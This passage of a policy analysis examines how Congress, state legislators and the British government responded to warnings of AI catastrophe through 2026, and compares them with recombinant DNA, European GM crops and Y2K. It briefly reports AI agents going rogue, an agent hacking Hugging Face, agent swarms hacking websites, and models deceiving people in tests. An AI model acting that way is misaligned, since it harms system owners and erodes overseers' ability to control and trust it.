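Predictions of catastrophe played a small part in the public argument. Amodei, who was worried about severe risks from AI, had written against the moratorium in the *New York Times*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Her argument depended on uncertainty about how powerful AI would become, but not on the prospect of extinction. Senators most often repeated arguments about children, artists and the rights of states. Each had an organised constituency, including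 parents' groups, the music industry and governors, which fits Mayhew's reasoning about re-election.

Senators concerned about children and songwriters thus preserved the states' power to legislate on catastrophic risk. Without that vote, California would have had far less reason to pass SB 53 two months later. A campaigner against extinction could reasonably conclude that allies with other concerns are more useful in Congress than converts, at least for blocking a bill, since passing one also requires the allies to agree on its contents.

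### Britain's unwritten bill

The British government responded to extinction warnings faster than any American legislature. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a plan to regulate AI lightly, through existing agencies. That autumn Sunak quoted the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech. He said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. In November he convened an international summit. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which disputes one of the main arguments for existential risk from AI, cites the summit as evidence of the idea's growing influence on policy.

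At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak also created the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. He did not ask Parliament for a law, and said Britain should not rush to regulate. A prime minister can call a summit and set up a testing body without winning a vote, so only a few people at the top of government had to believe the warnings.

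The Labour Party went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising to impose binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the intention to place requirements on those companies but announced no bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers were delaying the legislation to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month ministers also renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its public emphasis towards crime and national security. They had still not introduced the bill by the end of 2025.

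Parliament did keep the other promise in that sentence, with a data law in June 2025 that made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The same party had made both promises on the same day, but deepfakes had identifiable victims and no powerful defenders, while the frontier bill would have affected American companies at a time when Britain wanted their investment. Ministers may still have believed in catastrophic risk, since they continued to fund the institute. Concern about that risk had led to a summit, but it did not get a bill written.

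### Fear in Congress, spring 2026

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties spoke about catastrophe in their own words. A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI and American power on 16 April, soon after Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Robert Atkinson, who founded a think tank on technology policy, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

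Crane's question stood out partly because his colleagues raised such different concerns. One asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about pornographic deepfakes. A Republican from Virginia feared that AI might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. A Democrat from Arizona objected to the use of AI in the war with Iran. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised a company's automated factories and asked how congressional districts could attract AI businesses. Min, a California Democrat, predicted "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on constituents.

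Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried more about his colleagues than about the technology. He said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits, and imagined looking back in ten years with "the house on fire". A roundtable suits members with such doubts because they can express alarm without drafting anything. Some of their colleagues began drafting, and by July Congress had proposals for licensed outside organisations to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes.

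State legislators had meanwhile stopped waiting for Congress. In 2025 Bores founded a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", whose nine members, none of them Republican, came from seven states, including California, New York and Illinois. They shared draft language and compared what lobbyists told each of them, because, Bores told Axios, lobbyists were "sometimes saying different things to different people". Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, said the chat made her less afraid to take on bills that would attract heavy lobbying. The chat helps to explain why frontier AI laws in different states are so similar. It also means that their passage is not independent evidence of alarm in each legislature.

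## How Congress responded to the extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections and with Congress still away from Washington, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly, and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he quit. Several current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger called him "correct", and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

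### The first week

By Friday, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Even sixty members would be about one in nine of the 535 voting members of Congress.

Rozen, who covered the week for Reuters, found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from company staff because it included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, called for new rules. Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly did too, with Kelly writing that "Washington needs to wake up." Reporters consider both men possible presidential candidates in 2028.

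The members of Congress who responded agreed on little beyond the urgency. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, posted a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said Congress could not ignore the subject, but he also said "we need AI to flourish".

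AI companies were also asking for rules. On 9 September OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety requirements, because some of its own agents had gone rogue and AI might soon speed up its own development. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Also in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in frontier development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. These statements made it harder for legislators to argue, as opponents of regulation usually do, that it would hurt an industry that does not want it. However, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to do what the companies asked.

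### Bills older than the warning

Members who wanted to do more than make a statement mostly turned to already-drafted bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by 14 September. The table lists the main proposals on frontier AI.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | When it became public | What it would do |
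|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Draft in June 2026 | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; block state laws on AI development for three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | July 2026 | Require a way to shut down powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
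| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner (D) | July 2026 | Give the National Security Agency access to frontier models before release |
| Unpublished Senate draft | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Under negotiation since at least July 2026 | Set federal rules on catastrophic risk |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 23 September 2026 | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
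| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Late September 2026 | Create a federal safety board that sets enforceable standards |

Five of the seven were under way before Coxon wrote anything. Two of those had also begun before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its agents had hacked the platform Hugging Face.

Ted Lieu, who had signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, used the new attention to promote the AI Kill Switch Act. California's SB 1047 had contained a similar shutdown requirement, but no state frontier law has since adopted one. Lieu's bill also says who could use the switch, which divided people who liked the general idea. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that his was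 the only idea with a chance in the short run and that a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections.

In mid-September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their year-old testing bill. Hawley had earlier called the bill "pretty modest" and stressed national security, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. In the letter, which Solender (2026) obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the senators cited a few weeks' worth of incidents. They argued that swarms of AI agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to computer networks. Hawley had also written to OpenAI the day after Coxon's post, but he asked about the Hugging Face hack.

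The most comprehensive of the older bills came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes their 269-page first draft. The draft would have made the largest developers undergo outside audits twice a year, which no state required at the time, and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, which AI safety advocates, civil society groups and labour groups all criticised. Trahan said in September that the bill should "just be the start".

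### The superintelligence ban

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, promised their bill within days of Coxon's post and unveiled it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) sets out its terms. The bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's approval before releasing it. The department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

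This bill depends more clearly on a worst-case prediction than any other bill that autumn. A legislator worried about hacking or job losses could support the Hawley-Blumenthal tests, but would have little reason to outlaw a machine that nobody has built. But when Sanders presented the bill, he also warned of dangers besides extinction, including a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and threats to democracy and the financial system. He cited the industry leaders' own statements, arguing that if they admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue.

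The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Its sponsors will have to fix this wording, because AI models have already deceived people in tests and in the July incidents. Depending on how strictly the new department read it, the ban might cover products that people use now. Casar said, however, that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

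Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary. He accepts the danger but not the ban, which is much the same position as that of most of the public, who prefer slowing AI development to stopping it.

It is hard to know how much Coxon influenced the sponsors. Sanders was already promising a bill by 10 September, two days after the post. That is little time to plan a new federal department, so he and Casar had probably begun earlier. The warning drew attention to their proposal and may have made them move faster.

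### Leaders without urgency

When the warnings came, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until the election. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members in Washington until they had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson planned to bring an AI-related bill to the floor in those four days, but it was about data centres, the one part of the subject on which many voters already had a strong local opinion. That choice is what one would expect from Mayhew's reasoning about re-election.

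Johnson said on 15 September that the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes his argument that companies "can self-police", and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. But hardly anyone in Congress was proposing a moratorium. Johnson avoided discussing the kill switch, the tests and the safety frameworks by answering the most drastic proposal instead. His point about China is much weaker against those other measures, because they would all have let companies go on developing AI.

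Trump had gone further the day before, calling the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "hoax" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also questioned the companies' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

In Zaller's theory, a message of this kind from a party leader should persuade the rest of the party, but several Republican senators did not follow. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to turn some of them into law later. Ted Cruz of Texas said he shared the concerns about safety. Hawley wanted mandatory tests. But Republican senators did not treat the matter as pressing. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their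 party's weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post. John Barrasso of Wyoming, whose job was to count Republican votes, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote, given the short time left and the party's other priorities.

The senior Democrat on one committee also doubted the warnings. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, saying it would be a waste for staff to learn the subject when such a committee could "do that work for me". One anonymous remark cannot show how common this view was, but it fits Kuran and Sunstein's idea that doubters keep quiet in public once an alarm becomes popular.

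Other Democrats wanted to act after the election. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority for the next Congress and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. Greg Landsman of Ohio called the problem "so straightforward" compared with the national debt, since even the industry wanted regulation. They may have been sincere, but they also had an issue to campaign on, and less reason to accept a weak compromise in September if they expected to write a stronger bill in January.

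### Nineteen days of Senate talks

The bill with the best chance of passing came from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans: Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader, who controls what the Senate votes on. It built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Thune told Reuters in July that he had been working on the new bill "for quite a while". On 10 September, people involved told Gold that it was the only viable option before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week.

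The talks looked less promising a day later, when Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, made her concerns public (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Cantwell, who was not one of the negotiators, wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, identified OpenAI as the talks' strongest supporter.

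Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care", which would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was meeting this duty. SB 1047 had contained much the same standard when Newsom vetoed it.

On 16 September, a week after Lehane said the policy window was open, Everett and Gold called it "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated by that".

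The senators disagreed about how strict federal rules should be and whether they should replace the states' laws, but not about whether AI is dangerous. Cruz had talked about catastrophic risks on the daytime television show *The View*. Jacobson and colleagues found much the same among state legislators, whose agreement on a danger did not bring agreement on the remedy. Preemption had been in dispute since at least the failed moratorium of 2025, and the warnings arguably made it harder to settle. A senator who has just become more afraid of AI has more reason to want a federal law, but also more reason to protect the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

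Cruz's description of the draft also shows how legislators can narrow a prediction when they turn it into a bill. Coxon had warned of AI escaping human control and killing everyone. Cruz said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which people could cause by misusing AI that remained under human control.

### An objection and an accord

On 29 September, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass a new AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. It would also require developers to write safety plans,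 give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

Warner told the Senate the bill was "as pared down as possible". According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the version he introduced on 21 July would have made developers hand their models to the National Security Agency 21 days before release and fined them at least $100,000 a day if they did not. The September version replaced the agency with a civilian department and called for more than twice as much notice.

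Cruz objected, saying the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, mentioned the race with China and warned against legislating hastily. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) takes its account of the objection from Warner's office. It adds that the Senate did pass two other Warner bills that week, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

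Warner must have expected Cruz to object, since Cruz was negotiating a rival bill. But asking for unanimous consent puts the objector on record, and Warner's co-sponsor, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, used the occasion to ask whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would really regulate themselves. Cruz's objection also spared the other senators from having to say whether they would have voted for the bill, so the episode shows only the positions of Cruz and the sponsors.

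Across town, Trump was having lunch with Johnson and the heads of the big technology companies. Afterwards the White House released a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal monitoring, outside evaluators and oversight by the company's board, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and, when asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, said, "Because they're outstanding people."

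On paper, the accord goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because the companies promised outside evaluation, which the law does not require. But California can fine a company that breaks SB 53, while a company that breaks the accord faces no government penalty. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the accord a positive step in many ways, though his article *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* also lists questions it leaves unanswered (Londono, 2026). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

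According to Roll Call, the signatories accepted that Congress might eventually have good reason to write their promises into law. Tillis had wanted a similar order, with industry rules first and legislation later. The signatories' position also gave Johnson something to cite when reporters on the White House drive asked about legislation. He promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise a bill.

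The same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and he asked Congress to put the new name into law. He had said the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. If the name catches on, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence will have to explain that they don't want to ban everything the government calls by that name. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The executive branch had responded to the alarm in its own way without needing a legislative vote, much as Rishi Sunak had in Britain in 2023.

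### What the prediction added to the incidents

Other events besides Coxon's post could have alarmed Congress that September. AI agents had been breaking into outside systems since July, and several lawmakers had already written to OpenAI about it. OpenAI asked for federal rules one day after the post, and that request from the leading company could have swayed some members by itself. An election was also approaching.

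Timing is the best evidence that the prediction mattered. Congress had known about the Hugging Face hack for weeks, but mainly members who already followed AI had reacted. The wider reaction began within hours or days of Coxon's post, and those who joined in said they were responding to what he and his colleagues had written. In July, more than a thousand company employees had signed an open letter that did not mention extinction, and no comparable rush of statements followed. Coxon's resignation, which included the word "kill", seems to have reached more of Congress than the letter did. However, the letter came before most of the news about rogue agents, and that news may have prepared legislators to believe the next warning.

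The hardest possibility to rule out is that the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's post worked together. In Engagious' focus groups that August, people found catastrophe plausible once they had heard about the hack. The hack gave members of Congress a recent, concrete example of AI escaping control, and the post gave those who read it an insider's view of where that might lead. If the two worked together, we can't separate how much of the reaction each one caused. A similar resignation in a year without incidents would help show how much effect a warning has by itself.

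The prediction had less visible effect on what the bills contained. Hawley and Blumenthal based their arguments on hacking, and much of the floor debate on Warner's bill was also about hacking. Andy Kim of New Jersey, for example, cited the incidents that companies had recently disclosed. Only the Sanders-Casar bill was about extinction, and its sponsors had probably started work on it before the prediction. Most of the other bills were finished proposals whose sponsors had been waiting for a problem to attach them to, as Kingdon would expect.

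Despite the warnings, none of these bills got a committee vote before the election. Five months earlier, the Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would protect children from AI chatbots, according to *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Hawley, Blumenthal, Murphy and Warner all sponsored it, and all four also spoke up or wrote bills about frontier AI, so the sponsors do not explain the difference. The subject may explain it, since chatbots have harmed identifiable children and the parents have organised. The choice of committee may also have mattered, because the frontier talks ran through Cruz's Commerce Committee, where they also had to deal with the argument about state laws.

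### Campaign money and the November elections

AI companies and their investors had been preparing for these elections for more than a year. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with commitments of more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The group wants one national set of rules instead of many state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

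The donors made these commitments long before September, so they were not reacting to Coxon, but the money could still have affected how members reacted to him. A legislator who had watched Leading the Future target Bores knew that sponsoring a frontier AI law might draw similar opposition. But Anthropic's donation offered some protection to legislators who wanted such a law, and most of the Republicans who resisted legislation in September had opposed regulation before either group existed. It is difficult to tell whether members resisted because they feared a donor or because they already agreed with one.

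At least one senator expected AI to help him with voters. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported in July that Warner had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign in Virginia, a state with many data centres and an ongoing dispute over them. Nationally, few people based their vote on AI, except in local ballots on data centres, so members of Congress stood to gain or lose little on 3 November from how they had responded to the extinction warnings. Schatz had said that the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

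When members came back, they resumed the argument over who should be in charge. Obernolte and Trahan released a revised outline of their bill, which would now create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the candidates for majority leader, urging them to put AI safety on their first-day agenda. Gallego had turned his September proposal into a formal resolution for a Senate select committee with the power to subpoena executives. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, blames the delay on committees that each claim the subject. A select committee might end that contest, but some members had disliked the idea in September because it would take work away from their own committees.

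Cruz, Klobuchar and Cantwell had disagreed about the rules themselves, so Faisal goes too far in saying that the fight is about who leads and not about policy. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by the end of November. Any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

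## Worst-case predictions about earlier technologies

Elected officials had to respond to warnings of technological disaster long before AI, and we know how the older cases turned out. Three of them differ in whether experts or the public were worried. In 1974, molecular biologists warned about their own experiments. In the late 1990s, European voters distrusted genetically modified crops that scientific bodies considered no more dangerous than other crops. At the same time, computer specialists and governments both warned that machines would fail on 1 January 2000.

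### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 eleven prominent American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses. They feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease, but admitted that they had little evidence either way. Researchers complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 150 of them agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into guidelines dated 23 June 1976.

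That same day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on the subject. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for some of the riskier experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban them. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the hearings drew overflow crowds, and on 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments in the two highest-risk categories. It also voted to create a citizens' review board.

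Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research along with neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this in a letter to the council because he expected it to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He appointed ordinary residents instead. Cambridge Day counts seven, while Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, counts eight. Cambridge Day's list includes a physician, a scholar of urban development and a nun who worked as a nurse. None of the members had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

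The board unanimously decided to let the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. On 7 February 1977 the council wrote them into the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Laboratories had to train their staff and use weakened bacteria for riskier work. They also had to check whether the bacteria survived in workers' intestines and report any unusual illness. A new city committee could inspect them, and the city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. The most hazardous class of experiments remained forbidden. The vote was 9–0, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci supported the ordinance.

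The board could reach this decision without estimating the odds of an epidemic. It could allow the work, add precautions, and require monitoring that would show whether the fear was justified. The council could agree on that much more easily than on a ban. But a citizens' jury relies on what its witnesses tell it. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the data on their side and the more polished argument, and two famous universities could supply plenty of people to make it.

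Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977, and Senator Edward Kennedy's proposed a national commission to regulate it. That June, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become a germ that causes epidemics. Experiments also suggested that bacteria already exchange genes with unrelated organisms in nature. Many scientists, including some who had signed the 1974 letter, now lobbied against federal legislation. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September, and by the end of 1978 every bill had failed.

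The scientists had learned something, but they also had a reason to want the bills to fail. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the agreement at Falmouth was only about epidemics, but that people came to present it as agreement that the work was safe in general. Legislators had little independent knowledge to help them notice the difference, and most accepted the scientists' reassurance as they had earlier accepted their warnings.

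### Genetically modified crops in Europe

By the 1990s companies were using the same basic technique on maize, soya and rapeseed. Campaigners warned of irreversible damage, such as engineered genes spreading through the countryside or hidden harm to people's health. A few scientists agreed, but most scientific bodies saw no special danger. In October 2001 the European Commission reviewed 81 safety projects by more than 400 research teams. FoodNavigator's *Biotech foods safe, EU report declares* (2001) quotes its finding of no new risks "beyond the usual uncertainties of conventional plant breeding". A week later, according to CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects*, several governments again refused to resume approvals, and Germany's agriculture minister called the Commission's plan to resume them "incomprehensible and groundless".

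Approvals had stopped three years earlier, although nobody had formally decided to stop them. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) explains how the procedure allowed this. A company applied to one national government, which assessed the product. If another government objected, the Commission consulted its own scientists and proposed a decision, which a large majority of governments had to approve. The procedure had no overall deadline. After October 1998 governments kept asking for more information, and when a product passed every stage, the national authority sometimes withheld its final consent.

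In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new approvals of genetically modified products suspended until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing them. A Canadian government chronology, *Dispute Settlement*, lists six more countries that called for a "thoroughly precautionary approach". The five countries seeking the suspension then held 30 of the member governments' 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The European Commission could still approve a product itself once the governments were deadlocked, but it chose not to until May 2004, after the labelling rules were in place.

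Six countries also imposed a total of nine bans on individual products that the EU had already approved. EU scientific reviews found none of them justified, but the Commission took none of the governments to court. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006) summarises the ruling that there had been a general moratorium in practice and that no national ban was based on a proper risk assessment. The judges treated the moratorium as a procedural delay, so they did not have to rule on whether the crops were safe.

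Supporters of genetically modified crops often blamed opposition on public ignorance. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, tested that explanation with 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants knew little about the science, but their concerns mostly did not rest on mistakes about it. They wanted to know who needed these crops, who had decided to develop them, why nobody had told them before the food reached the shops, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They distrusted officials' refusal to admit any uncertainty, but they did not demand zero risk.

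People in the focus groups judged the officials by their record. British ministers had insisted for years that beef from herds with BSE, or "mad cow disease", was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that this beef had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Policymakers tended to treat BSE as an unlucky exception that had damaged public trust, but the participants saw it as typical of how such institutions behave. A scientific finding that the crops were safe could not remove their suspicion, because the finding reached them through the same institutions.

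People also saw little benefit for themselves in genetically modified food. *Biotechnology and the European public* reports a November 1999 survey in which Europeans had become more opposed to such food but still supported medical uses of the technology. Marris and colleagues add that people thought medical regulators gave out better information and assessed risks more carefully, so personal benefit was not the whole reason for the difference.

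Public distrust only partly explains what governments did. Marris and colleagues heard much the same arguments in all five countries, with little change as the controversy grew in Britain and France. Yet France and Italy joined the declaration to suspend approvals, Germany signed only the statement urging precaution, and Britain and Spain signed neither. Focus groups cannot measure how many people held each view, but the contrast suggests that campaigns, farming interests and ministers' own calculations also mattered.

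The evidence for safety has grown since. Economidis, Cichocka and Högel concluded in 2010, based on more than 130 EU-funded projects, that genetically modified organisms are "not per se more risky" than conventional plant breeding. A minority of scientists still disputes that there is a consensus. In the same 2010 volume, Marc Van Montagu, a pioneer of plant genetic engineering, concedes that he and his colleagues had been reluctant to spend time and money studying environmental effects. He also writes that science can certify the existence of danger, "but not its absence". A government that promises to wait until scientists have proved a product safe can therefore wait indefinitely, however many studies they complete. Messages about the scientific consensus on climate change show a similar gap between accepting what scientists say and supporting a policy, but in Europe people doubted the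 institutions more than the science.

### The year 2000 computer problem

To save expensive memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so in 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900. It could then reject a valid credit card or miscalculate a pension. The most extreme forecasters expected failures in power, banking and transport to trigger one another until society collapsed. They worried especially about hard-to-check chips embedded in lifts, pumps and control systems.

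Hardly any specialists denied that the Y2K fault existed, but they disagreed about how much damage it would do, and some officials admitted that they did not know. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the subject, said in June 1998 that it might be "a bump in the road" or cause a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. By early 1999 his committee considered talk of the death of civilisation exaggerated but the problem "very real" (Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*). Australia's Treasury, quoted in the Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, was calmer and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

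Congress acted on the Y2K problem with little of the conflict it has had over AI. Nobody could postpone the deadline, and no industry stood to lose from the repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists 35 hearings, $3.35 billion in emergency funding and two laws. One law protected companies that shared information about the problem in good faith, and the other discouraged lawsuits. American government and business spent about $100 billion in all. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion but rest on weak evidence.

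Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be a century overdue. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the most serious British case, a hospital computer system miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) collects these examples. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international year 2000 work, believes the repairs prevented far worse. Engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward, and when a Swedish nuclear plant did this in 1998, the reactor shut down. The British military found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

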